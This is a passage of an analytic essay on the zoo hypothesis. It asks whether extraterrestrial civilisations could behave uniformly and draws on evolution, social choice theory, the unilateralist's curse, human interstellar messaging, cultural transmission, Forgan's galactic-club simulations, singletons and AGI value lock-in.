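The fertility decline is weak evidence that a restrained civilisation would stay restrained, because the decline is only a few generations old and one group making up less than a thousandth of humanity could eventually reverse it. The Hutterites show that such a reversal isn't inevitable. Predictions about birth rates have been unreliable even over short periods. In 2009, *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* cited a projection that world population would peak at around 9 billion in about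 2075. The United Nations' 2024 projection puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

### Whether only restrained civilisations survive

Some astronomers have argued that selection favours restraint, because expansionist civilisations destroy themselves. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who predicted in 1984 that only civilisations that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive, and that they would fill the Galaxy with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations do not last long once they invent apocalyptic weapons, so those that survive long enough to colonise the Galaxy would be the least likely to conquer it. They accepted that this peacefulness would have to extend, "with very high precision", to every state and individual.

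A danger that destroys aggressive civilisations would certainly make the survivors more peaceful on average, but Hart's objection to mechanisms that work only most of the time still applies. Hanson also doubts that reluctance to fight implies reluctance to colonise, because he knows of no lasting correlation between the two. Even if a single catastrophe did select for weak colonising tendencies, he expects stronger ones to return "if variation was still allowed".

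Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, who proposed the sustainability solution in 2009, base their case on resources instead of weapons. Human populations that grow exponentially tend to exhaust the resources they depend on, and Haqq-Misra and Baum cite the population decline on Easter Island as an example. Other populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have grown slowly and are no less intelligent. Extraterrestrials might similarly have grown slowly from the start, slowed in time to avoid collapse, or collapsed and left a "graveyard civilisation". Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude that the silence is evidence only against *exponentially expanding* civilisations.

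This explanation has the advantage that its cause applies to every civilisation, whatever its motives. No civilisation can grow exponentially for long. If one started out using the whole energy output of a single star and its demand rose by 1% a year, it would need the output of 100 billion stars after about 2,500 years. In that time, light would have crossed only a fortieth of the Galaxy.

But even very slow growth would fill the Galaxy. If the number of settled stars doubled once every 27 million years, one settled star would become 100 billion in about a billion years. No plausible shortage of resources would force a civilisation to grow more slowly than that. Sustainable civilisations could therefore explain an empty Galaxy only if they stopped spreading almost completely.

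In 2014, Wright and colleagues raised the general objection that the sustainability solution rests on confusing growth within a civilisation with the spread of civilisations. They compare settling the Galaxy to the first human migrations out of Africa. Individual tribes could exhaust their land, but the total population kept growing as long as new tribes could move into empty territory. For interstellar colonists, that territory is other stars. Colonies so far apart could not act as a single culture, so the collapse of one need not bring down the rest.

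Wright and colleagues add that sustainability would make colonisation easier, because long-lived civilisations have more time to launch ships. The sustainability solution therefore works only if every civilisation either collapses before it founds a lasting colony or always chooses not to send one out.

*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) suggests that survivors might do nothing spectacular because they are too busy saving their planet's environment. That is believable for a civilisation in the middle of an ecological crisis, but much less so for one that brought its environment under control a million years ago. It also requires a shared motive, which the appeal to physical limits had seemed to make unnecessary.

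### Whether evolution would produce similar minds elsewhere

Members of one population share ancestors. Extraterrestrials presumably have separate ancestors, so any resemblance between their motives and ours would have to come from selection producing the same result more than once. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and they disagree about how much of it to expect.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we could replay the history of life from an early point, small accidents would change its course, and human-like intelligence would probably not appear. Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, disagreed in *Life's Solution* (2003). Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, and dolphins, sharks and the extinct ichthyosaurs all have streamlined bodies. He took such cases as evidence that life's problems have only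 a few good solutions, that evolution reaches them repeatedly, and that intelligence is one of them.

The philosopher Russell Powell, in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), objects to counting all cases of convergence equally. Closely related species share much of their genetic and developmental machinery, so they may arrive at the same solution because they inherited the same limitations. Convergence between distant lineages is better evidence that a solution would also appear on other planets. Powell thinks there is fairly good evidence of this kind for complex cognition, because it seems to have evolved separately in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in arthropods such as bees. All three groups still descend from a common ancestor on Earth.

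An experiment with bacteria gives some support to both sides. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors and kept them in the same conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster, and their cells became larger. After more than 30,000 generations, only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, although citrate had been available to all of them from the beginning.

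Even if Conway Morris is right about intelligence, intelligent species need not share their final goals. We might expect eyes, memory and learning to evolve repeatedly because they are useful for almost any goal. An octopus has eyes much like ours but usually lives alone and dies soon after breeding. If its descendants built a civilisation, they might care little about family or company. Convergence is a reason to expect, at most, that surviving species will want food, safety and offspring, or whatever serves the same purposes for them, and those wants are compatible with almost any policy towards Earth.

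### Minds that copy their goals exactly

Some minds might not evolve at all. A mind that runs as software could copy itself and check every copy against the original. If it made a trillion copies, each with a one in 10^15 chance of an undetected change to its goal, the chance that any copy had a different goal would be only about one in 1,000. With the mutation rate μ effectively zero, mutation–selection balance would leave no exceptions, and no minority with a different goal could arise and spread.

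Such a population could keep a policy of restraint indefinitely, which no population of ordinary organisms could be relied on to do. But the policy would come from the founder, not from selection. If the founder wanted to expand, all of its copies would too, and a population descended from a different founder might want something else.

When populations with different founders compete for the same resources, selection resumes even if copying is exact. Nobody's goals change, but the lineages whose goals lead them to make the most copies become more common. If one copy in 1,000 came from an expansionist founder and its lineage had a 2% advantage, half the copies would share that founder's goal after the same 349 generations. Exact copying therefore keeps a restrained population's descendants restrained, but it doesn't stop expansionist neighbours from outgrowing them.

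Even copies with identical goals may act differently if they have different information. To keep them consistent, their designer would have to give them a way to settle disagreements about what to do, or make them unable to act on their own judgement.

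## Collective choice: from many motives to one action

Members of a civilisation who want different things still have to settle on one policy, and it isn't obvious that this policy counts as the civilisation's motive. Conversely, people who all want the same thing can still act differently.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose a civilisation with three equally large factions has found a young planet. The civilisation could stay silent, send a message or visit. The factions rank these options as follows.

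| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silence | Message | Visit |
| 2 | Message | Visit | Silence |
| 3 | Visit | Silence | Message |

Factions 1 and 3 prefer silence to a message, factions 1 and 2 prefer a message to a visit, and factions 2 and 3 prefer a visit to silence. Every option loses to another by two to one, so the majority has no favourite even though each faction has clear preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses it to introduce the subject.

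The civilisation's action may then depend on the order of its votes. If it first compares silence with a message, silence wins but then loses to a visit. If it first compares a message with a visit, the message wins but then loses to silence. If it first compares silence with a visit, the visit wins but then loses to a message. Whoever chooses the order can therefore produce any of the three outcomes, and an outsider who saw only the outcome might conclude that the civilisation loves solitude or wants company.

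Hart objected that a civilisation would have to keep the same policy throughout its history. Cycles make this harder, because the policy could keep changing even if nobody's motives did. But cycles need not be common. If three voters each rank three options at random, a cycle appears one time in 18.

### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting. He wanted a rule that meets five conditions:

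1. It works for every combination of rankings that the members might have.
2. It always gives the group a coherent ranking, which may contain ties but never a cycle.
3. If every member prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
4. No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group's ranking follows whatever the others want.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

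Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails the second condition, as the three factions show. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, always gives a coherent result but fails the fifth. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, silence, a message and a visit get three points each. Now suppose faction 2 moves visits to last place. Silence rises to four points and a message stays at three, although no faction has changed how it ranks silence against a message.

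Arrow showed that no rule meeting his conditions turns *every possible* set of rankings into a coherent group ranking. This does not rule out a group acting as one, because a rule that would fail for some imaginary population may work perfectly well for the real one, and a group can also give up one of the conditions. So it goes too far to conclude from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion, as some followers of the political scientist William Riker do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

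For each condition except coherence, *Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Kravitz, 2009) gives an example of what a group can do if it drops that condition. The group can make someone with consistent preferences king, write a ranking into its constitution and ignore what anyone wants, use the Borda count, or use majority voting where members' preferences are suitably limited. Relaxing coherence is less promising. Allan Gibbard showed that if only the group's strict preferences have to be consistent, and not its ties, every remaining rule creates an oligarchy whose members can each block any group preference that goes against their own.

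The constitution is the most useful of these for the zoo hypothesis. A king's policy may end when he dies, but a constitutional ban on contact could stay in force after everyone who wanted it has died. The civilisation would then behave as if it had a constant motive, though perhaps none of its living members would share it.

### Agreeing on what the choice is about

*Black's Single-Peakedness Condition* describes how the economist Duncan Black rediscovered majority cycles in the 1940s and, while looking for a way to avoid them, thought of single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options along one line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Black proved that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always gives a coherent ranking. The winner is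 the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

We can order the civilisation's options from cautious to bold as silence, message, visit. The rankings of factions 1 and 2 fit this order, but faction 3 ranks the middle option last, perhaps because it thinks a message would give away the civilisation's position and achieve nothing. If faction 3 instead preferred a visit, then a message, then silence, a message would beat both alternatives by two to one, and the majority's ranking would match faction 2's.

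Rearranging the line would not help the original factions, because Condorcet's rankings are not single-peaked on any line, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. When rankings of three options are single-peaked, the middle option is nobody's last choice, but here each option is somebody's last choice.

Single-peakedness requires much less than a shared motive. In the encyclopedia's example, three bears disagree about how hot their porridge should be, but they all judge it by temperature, and warm porridge wins. A civilisation could have a stable policy on contact if everyone judged the options by how risky they were, even if some members liked risk. The policy would follow the median member, so it wouldn't change if the boldest members became bolder. Two civilisations with the same range of opinion could choose differently if their median members differed.

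Work by Christian List and others, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. But contact with another species involves risk, cost, curiosity and moral duty, and people may weigh these differently. Black's result does not extend to options that differ in more than one respect.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found that under certain conditions on how opinions are spread, no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite policy. A civilisation that had adopted that policy and required a 64% majority to change it could therefore keep it as long as opinion stayed the same.

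### How a group can decide what none of its members want

Voting on reasons creates another difficulty. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine the employees who own a company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. All agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. They judge these points as follows.

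| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee is consistent. If they vote on the pay rise directly, they keep it unanimously. If they vote on the three reasons and draw the conclusion from the results, they give it up, even though none of them thinks they should. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The group must either contradict itself or overrule a majority of its members on at least one question.

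A civilisation might face the same choice if it asked whether anyone could receive a message, whether contact would be safe and whether it could afford a transmitter. A majority could answer yes to each question while every citizen opposed transmitting. If the civilisation acted on those votes and transmitted, the citizens' wishes would not explain the message.

The questions can also arise at different times. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. By September, those promises affect whether it can avoid cutting other spending. An old civilisation would have a very long record of past commitments, and consistency with that record might matter more than what anyone currently wants.

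List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything it implies. As with Arrow's theorem, groups can avoid this result by giving up one of the requirements. They can talk until their views line up from left to right, let a director resolve contradictions, or decide in advance that votes on the reasons take priority.

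A group can also avoid contradictions by leaving some questions undecided. With k propositions, it would endorse only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. The employees have four propositions, so each would need more than 75% support. Two votes out of three would not be enough to endorse any of the reasons, so the company could keep the rise without contradicting itself. List and Pettit warn that a group that needed such wide agreement to act would usually get nothing done.

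For a company this is a serious drawback, but for the zoo hypothesis it might be an advantage. A civilisation that needed 75% support before approaching another planet would leave Earth alone by default, so its silence could result from indecision and require no motive. However, the voting rule governs only what the civilisation does as a body, and a citizen with a transmitter might contact Earth without waiting for a vote.

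### The unilateralist's curse

Even a population that shares one admirable motive can have such citizens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want to take an action only if it is good for everyone. Any one of them can take it alone. None knows the action's true value, so each makes an estimate, which may be too high or too low, and acts if the estimate is positive.

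Suppose V is −1, so that the act is harmful, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts by mistake if its error is above 1, which has a probability p of about 16%. The chance that at least one of N agents acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is 58% for five agents and 97% for twenty. The formula is another form of the earlier p^N calculation, but the exceptions here come from honest mistakes instead of different motives. The next table includes more harmful acts.

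| True value of the act | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 13% |

Bostrom and colleagues call this bias towards action the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Averaging many estimates tends to cancel out their errors, but the highest estimate becomes more exaggerated as the group grows. In the example with V = −1, the highest estimate averages about +0.2 among five agents and about +0.9 among twenty.

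One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, though many others could have done so before him. He thought a few could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. One landowner's misjudgement was enough to cause this damage, though Austin also wanted something to hunt, so he was not quite the selfless agent of the model.

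Even if every civilisation in the Galaxy wanted only what was best for Earth, and contact would harm us, the zoo could fail because one of them misjudged the harm. For the chance of any such mistake among 10,000 civilisations to be below 1%, the harm would have to be almost five times the size of a typical error. They would presumably also reconsider their estimates, and each new one would be another chance to get it wrong.

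The calculation assumes independent errors, so it overstates the risk that someone will act when agents rely on the same evidence. If all twenty agents made the same error, the chance that anyone acted would be 16%, the same as for one agent. Shared evidence could therefore make agents behave more uniformly without changing their motives, but it would also lead them all to make the same mistakes.

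The bias reverses when an action needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose twenty civilisations have agreed to contact Earth only if none of them objects, and that contact would be good, with a value of +1. There is a 97% chance that at least one would misjudge it and object. If they all respected that veto, Earth would hear nothing, even though most of the civilisations favoured contact.

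### How to lift the curse, and whether to

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become reluctant enough to cancel out the bias towards acting. The most obvious method is to share their information and arguments first. This may not work if they cannot identify each other, or if the information is itself dangerous, such as a recipe for a virus. They may also still disagree afterwards.

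Agents who cannot communicate can correct for the bias on their own. Each should ask how good the act would be if everyone else had decided against it, because only then does the agent's own decision make a difference. In the paper's example, the act's value and each agent's error in estimating it both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act if its estimate is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four.

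With that threshold, the chance that any of four agents takes an action with a true value of −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. If the true value is +1, there is still a 94% chance that somebody acts. The threshold therefore makes harmful action much less likely and beneficial action only slightly less likely. Civilisations that had never met could use it, but they would need a rough idea of how many others there were and would have to trust them to reason the same way. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that human beings could usually manage the calculation.

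An easier method is for each agent to keep their own opinion but let the group decide, which "The Unilateralist's Curse" summarises as "comply in action, defy in thought". In its example of five agents, even an arbitrary rule that only the tallest may decide cuts the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote cuts it to about 3%. If no vote is possible, each agent can choose to act only if they believe a majority would approve.

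It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues leave this open, including whether a country should have a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result. Giving a vote only to those able to act would exclude people who thought the idea so bad that they never developed the means, as well as all the people it would affect.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* starts from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote including the public might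 have supported Ellsberg. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by offsetting that deference.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* raises a different objection, that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents, when agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That is right, and the paper's own thresholds illustrate it, but caution only makes exceptions rarer. Whether unilateral acts usually turn out well does not matter for uniformity either, since Ellsberg was an exception whether or not he was right.

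### Messages from Earth

Humans have been sending messages to the stars for about fifty years without ever deciding to as a species. *We sent a message to aliens 50 years ago* (Rosa-Aquino, 2024) describes the 1974 Arecibo transmission as humanity's first message to life beyond Earth, though a Soviet group had sent Morse code towards Venus in 1962. The senders of some of the better-known messages had very different reasons.

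| Year | Who sent it, and why | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, to mark the telescope's refurbishment | A star cluster 25,000 light years away |
| 1983 | Two Japanese astronomers, for the anniversary of a comics magazine | Altair, 17 light years away |
| 1999 and 2003 | A private project called Cosmic Call, with a message by two scientists | Nine stars, 32 to 69 light years away |
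| 2001 | Russian teenagers and an astronomer, who included a theremin concert | Six stars, 46 to 68 light years away |
| 2008 | NASA, to celebrate a Beatles song | Polaris, about 430 light years away |

Very few people had to agree for a transmission to go ahead. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) describes how Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, who wrote the scientific part of Cosmic Call, learned of a large dish at Evpatoria in Crimea. This led them to Alexander Zaitsev, an astronomer who used the dish to study planets and asteroids. Zaitsev agreed to oversee the transmissions, which gave Cosmic Call what it needed.

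In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Brin recalls helping to draft two protocols in the 1980s and early 1990s for scientists engaged in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The First Protocol asks anyone who detects a signal not to reply before "appropriate international consultations". The Second originally asked for similar consultations before anyone sent a message on their own initiative. According to Brin, later meetings removed that request, and he and his colleagues John Billingham and Michael Michaud resigned from SETI committees in protest.

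The protocols bind nobody because no government or international agency ever gave them legal force. Most of the scholarly groups that use large radio telescopes for SETI have voluntarily adopted the First Protocol as a guideline, but it does not define what counts as a consultation. Brin thinks the original Second Protocol might still have had some effect, because critics could have shown it to the owners of the Evpatoria dish, who might then have asked Zaitsev to explain himself. In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, he claims that none of the recent senders followed the letter or the spirit of the protocols. Brin is a party to this dispute, and the senders might describe it differently.

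Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute objects to compulsory consultation. He argues that since contact could conceivably be lethal, no level of risk would be acceptable, and a temporary pause would become a permanent ban. Brin replies that biologists avoided this outcome. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA research, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming it. But they were members of one profession who could gather in one place. Brin expected powerful laser transmitters to be in private hands within a decade or two, which would make a similar agreement about messages much harder to reach.

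The dispute also shows how people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Some critics of messaging suggest that if everybody else in the Galaxy is keeping quiet, they may know something we don't. Bostrom and colleagues similarly advise a potential unilateralist to take other people's restraint seriously. Zaitsev thought the others were silent because they lacked courage, and so humans should speak first. Under the rule that anyone may transmit, his opinion outweighed those of everyone who stayed silent.

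Nobody knows whether sending the messages was a mistake, so they are not a proven case of the curse. But some humans sent them within a few decades of our species acquiring the technology, even though most astronomers only listen. If other civilisations are anything like ours in this respect, they would find it hard to stay completely silent.

But the messages may have had no effect. Jim Benford writes on Centauri Dreams that he and Billingham considered the Cosmic Call messages highly unlikely to be received, because they would be weak by the time they arrived. The site's account of the project describes its transmitter as detectable up to 70 light years away. Both could be right, since a transmission that is detectable in principle is received only if someone has a large enough antenna pointed the right way at the right moment. Astronomers twenty light years away with telescopes like ours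 would probably have heard nothing from us so far, and some might conclude that humans had all agreed to keep quiet.

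## Contact, law and enforcement as sources of uniformity

The people who sent messages to the stars were not accountable to anyone, but members of a group usually behave more alike when they can watch, teach and punish one another. Contact between civilisations might therefore make them behave alike, even if they evolved separately and make decisions separately. They might do so because contact has spread a motive, or only because it has made them obey.

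### Copying the majority

In conformist transmission, people copy the most common behaviour more often than they would by copying at random. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson analysed it in a 1985 book. In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) give the example of a population in which 60% of people follow a practice. If the next generation copies at random, 60% will still follow it. If they favour the majority, the share might rise to 65%, and it will keep rising until everybody follows the practice, unless something opposes it.

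Boyd and Richerson's simplest formula is

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the share of people who follow the practice now, p′ is the share in the next generation, and D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. At full strength, a share of 60% grows to 99.8% in six generations. In a neighbouring group that starts at 40%, the share falls to 0.2% in the same time. The two groups began with similar habits and ended as near-unanimous opposites.

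Conformity can also keep groups different when people move between them. Henrich and Boyd imagine two neighbouring cultures with different ideas about the proper bride price, in which 5% of each generation learn from the other culture. Without conformity, the gap between the cultures would shrink by 10% per generation (Henrich and Boyd say 5%) and halve in about seven generations. With full-strength conformity and the same mixing, the formula settles with 94% of one group and 6% of the other favouring a given price, so the groups stay different but neither is uniform.

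Imitation is unlikely to make a whole galaxy alike, because it strengthens the local majority, and different civilisations may start with different majorities. However, *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* mentions models in which more conformity can reduce the differences between groups.

Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, doubt that imitation is enough to explain even human traditions. In their models, everyone in every group shares the same slight bias towards some behaviour. When people choose a point on a scale, such as how much to contribute to a common project, conformity alone cannot keep a group away from the point the bias favours, and all the groups eventually converge on it. Species that evolved separately would have less reason to share such a bias.

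In the models, groups stay distinct through norm reinforcement, which includes punishment, reward and the convenience of dealing with people who do things your way. Among the Turkana, for example, men who shirk dangerous cattle raids risk a beating from their age mates. The reinforcement in the models concerns markers of membership, such as dress or accent, and it can drive groups apart. A group may move away from what its members' bias favours to stay distinguishable from a similar neighbour. Two civilisations that met might therefore become less alike. Manning and colleagues do not expect this for behaviour that does not mark group membership, though they point out that anything easy to observe could become a marker.

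Power can help one culture spread at the expense of others. The Nuer began conquering the land of the Dinka, in what is now South Sudan, after 1820. More than a century later, according to Henrich and Boyd, many conquered Dinka had taken up Nuer practices and no Nuer had become Dinka. A civilisation with a similar advantage over all its neighbours could perhaps impose its customs on a galaxy, and the first civilisation to appear might have a very large advantage.

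### A first civilisation with time to spare

Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, simulated when civilisations appear in the Galaxy by drawing the times at random from a bell curve. He found that the first civilisation could be alone for a very long time, up to 300 million years by Forgan's account. It could then be present when each later civilisation began and guide them all towards a common culture.

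In his 2011 paper, Forgan replied that a head start is useful only if the older civilisation's influence arrives in time. For each civilisation and the next one to appear, he calculated

H = c²(IAT)² − distance²,

where c is the speed of light and IAT, the inter-arrival time, is the time between the two civilisations' first radio telescopes. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilisation can reach the younger one before it is able to listen. If H is negative, the younger one develops its own customs first. Suppose the two are 30,000 light years apart. If the second appears 50,000 years after the first, the signal can already have been arriving for 20,000 years. If it appears only 10,000 years after the first, the signal comes 20,000 years too late. For influence that requires a visit, the speed of a spacecraft replaces c and the test becomes much harder to pass.

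Forgan asked whether a "chain of culture" could run unbroken from each civilisation to the next. He placed 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilisations at random in a ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy, and ran each version 10,000 times. The chain broke repeatedly. He then ran a more detailed simulation with realistic histories of stars and planets. In its "Rare Earth" version, complex life needs stringent conditions, and gaps of up to 300 million years separate one civilisation from the next. The chain still broke at least once in all 30 runs. In a more crowded version, it was broken almost throughout.

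These results are hard to reconcile with the model's own settings. No two civilisations in the ring are more than 59,000 light years apart. Their arrival times have a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years in the main versions, so even 10,000 civilisations would appear roughly 380,000 years apart at the busiest time. Most signals should therefore arrive well before the next civilisation appears. A rough calculation from the same settings gives the following.

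| Civilisations | Average number of broken links | Chance of an unbroken chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 600 | effectively zero |

The discrepancy may come from a unit error. Forgan equates an H of about 2,000, measured in square kiloparsecs, with a head start of about 50 million years. But the square root of 2,000 is about 45 kiloparsecs, which light crosses in about 146,000 years. If the same error affected the simulations, all of them, including the 30 "Rare Earth" runs, would have to be repeated before we could rely on them. His conclusion looks wrong for a hundred civilisations, but it is still right for large populations, because a chain with thousands of links will almost certainly break somewhere.

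A broken link also matters less if the first civilisation still exists, because its signals will reach later newcomers even if they missed an earlier one. Forgan accepts that such a civilisation could repair the chain, but considers this improbable because the civilisation would have to appear early and last for an extremely long time.

### A club or several cliques

Forgan released a second paper on the subject as a preprint in September 2016. He counted how many groups civilisations form instead of testing links between consecutive ones. Each simulated civilisation has a position, an arrival time and a lifetime. The earliest leads a group, and every later civilisation joins if the leader's signal could reach its planet before it emerged and if the two have a period in which they can communicate. The earliest civilisation left over then leads a new group, and the process repeats until every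 civilisation is in a group. Forgan calls the result a Galactic Club if there is only one group, and Galactic Cliques if there are more.

Forgan ran each combination of settings 30 times. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years and their arrival times had a standard deviation of a million years, the number of groups fell to around three in populations above 1,000. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, every civilisation was its own group until the population passed 300. Hair's argument is stronger when arrivals are widely spread, because the first civilisation then has longer alone, but in Forgan's model a wide spread works against uniformity, because most civilisations appear after the leader has died.

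Forgan doubts that civilisations would all appear at about the same time unless something synchronised them, and even a gamma-ray burst would reach only part of the Galaxy's habitable region.

The paper gives three different figures for how long civilisations must last for a single club to form. The abstract puts the average lifetime at several million years. The results section puts it at more than about 250,000 years for all three spreads of arrival times. The conclusion requires *all* civilisations to last much longer than a million years and to arrive close together in time.

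Forgan's rule for joining a group helps to choose between these figures. A single group requires the first civilisation to be linked directly to the last, so the first has to survive for nearly the whole period in which civilisations appear. Five hundred arrival times drawn from a bell curve typically span about six standard deviations. That is about six million years for the narrowest spread he tested, which agrees with the abstract, and about 600 million years for the widest. A lifetime of 250,000 years is too short for any spread he tested.

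Forgan also concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilisation could not unite the Galaxy. He bases this on simulations in which the average lifetime is low but individual lifetimes vary a lot, and the earliest civilisation may die long before the last one appears. A civilisation that survived throughout would do much better, because its signals would cross the whole region in about 65,000 years and would already be present wherever a new civilisation emerged after that. Distance is therefore a smaller obstacle to Hair's proposal than the need for a civilisation to last, and to keep recommending the same policy, for as long as new civilisations appear.

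### What a signal can pass on

Forgan's method ignores influence through intermediaries, because a group includes only civilisations linked directly to its leader. Suppose civilisation A teaches B, then dies, and B later teaches C. If A's signals never reached C, the method puts C in a separate group, even though C may have learned A's customs from B. Christianity spread in this way, reaching most of the world through people who had never met an apostle. The number of groups may therefore be higher than the number of traditions.

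Intermediaries can distort what they pass on, though. If a rule against contact has a 95% chance of surviving each handover intact, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 handovers.

The method errs in the opposite direction when it treats a link as agreement. A young civilisation that receives a signal from an old one learns that somebody is there, and perhaps what they would like it to do, but it may have no reason to comply, just as most people who eat meat have heard the case for vegetarianism. Forgan calls his links "cultural connections" because the signal arrives before the newcomer can form its own customs about other civilisations. That makes influence possible, but the simulations don't model how strong it would be, so civilisations in the same group could still have many different policies.

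Forgan recognises that politics may change the outcome after cliques have formed. Cliques that meet might negotiate a common policy, one might force its policy on the rest, or they might agree to disagree. He also accepts that Earth may lie in the territory of a conservative clique that avoids contact. But a neighbouring clique could ignore its ban on contact, and in a crowded Galaxy several cliques might know that we are here.

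Norms that spread by signal pose a further difficulty for the zoo hypothesis. In Forgan's model, a civilisation learns the rules when it builds its first radio telescope, because the signal is already arriving. Humans have had radio telescopes since the 1930s and have detected no such signal. Perhaps the club tells newcomers the rules only once they are more advanced, because telling them earlier would break its own ban on contact. But until then, newcomers could transmit freely and contact other young civilisations without knowing that anyone objected.

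### One power at the top

Enforcement could produce uniform behaviour without any of this persuasion. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom used the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its territory. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant artificial intelligence could each be a singleton.

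The definition concerns only who makes the decisions, so the citizens of a democratic singleton might disagree about almost everything and change its policy at every election. But nobody could defy a current policy on a matter the singleton chose to control. A singleton could therefore enforce a ban on ancestor-simulations, stop a lone enthusiast from sending messages to other stars, or prevent fast-breeding factions from taking over. Without a singleton, each of these would require nearly every member of the civilisation to have the right motive.

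A singleton makes behaviour uniform only within its own territory. Two singletons in different parts of the Galaxy could have opposite policies on contact with Earth, while each enforced its own perfectly. Even a singleton that covered the whole Galaxy could not run it from the centre. If a colony 10,000 light years from the capital broke a ban on contact, news would take 10,000 years to reach the capital, and orders would take another 10,000 years to return. By then the forbidden message would have travelled 20,000 light years.

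The singleton would need police in every inhabited system who could act immediately and without instructions. It would also need to keep them loyal to the same policy for millions of years, far longer than any human institution has managed, even though they could hardly ever consult each other.

### Police who never change their minds

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such loyalty possible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that institutions built from AGI could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

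Storage is the easiest part of the argument. Readers of a written constitution cannot look up what its drafters would have thought about a problem they never imagined, but they could ask a stored mind, either a copy of a human mind or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. Digital error correction can protect such a mind from small faults for an extremely long time, and copies in many places can protect it from local disasters such as earthquakes.

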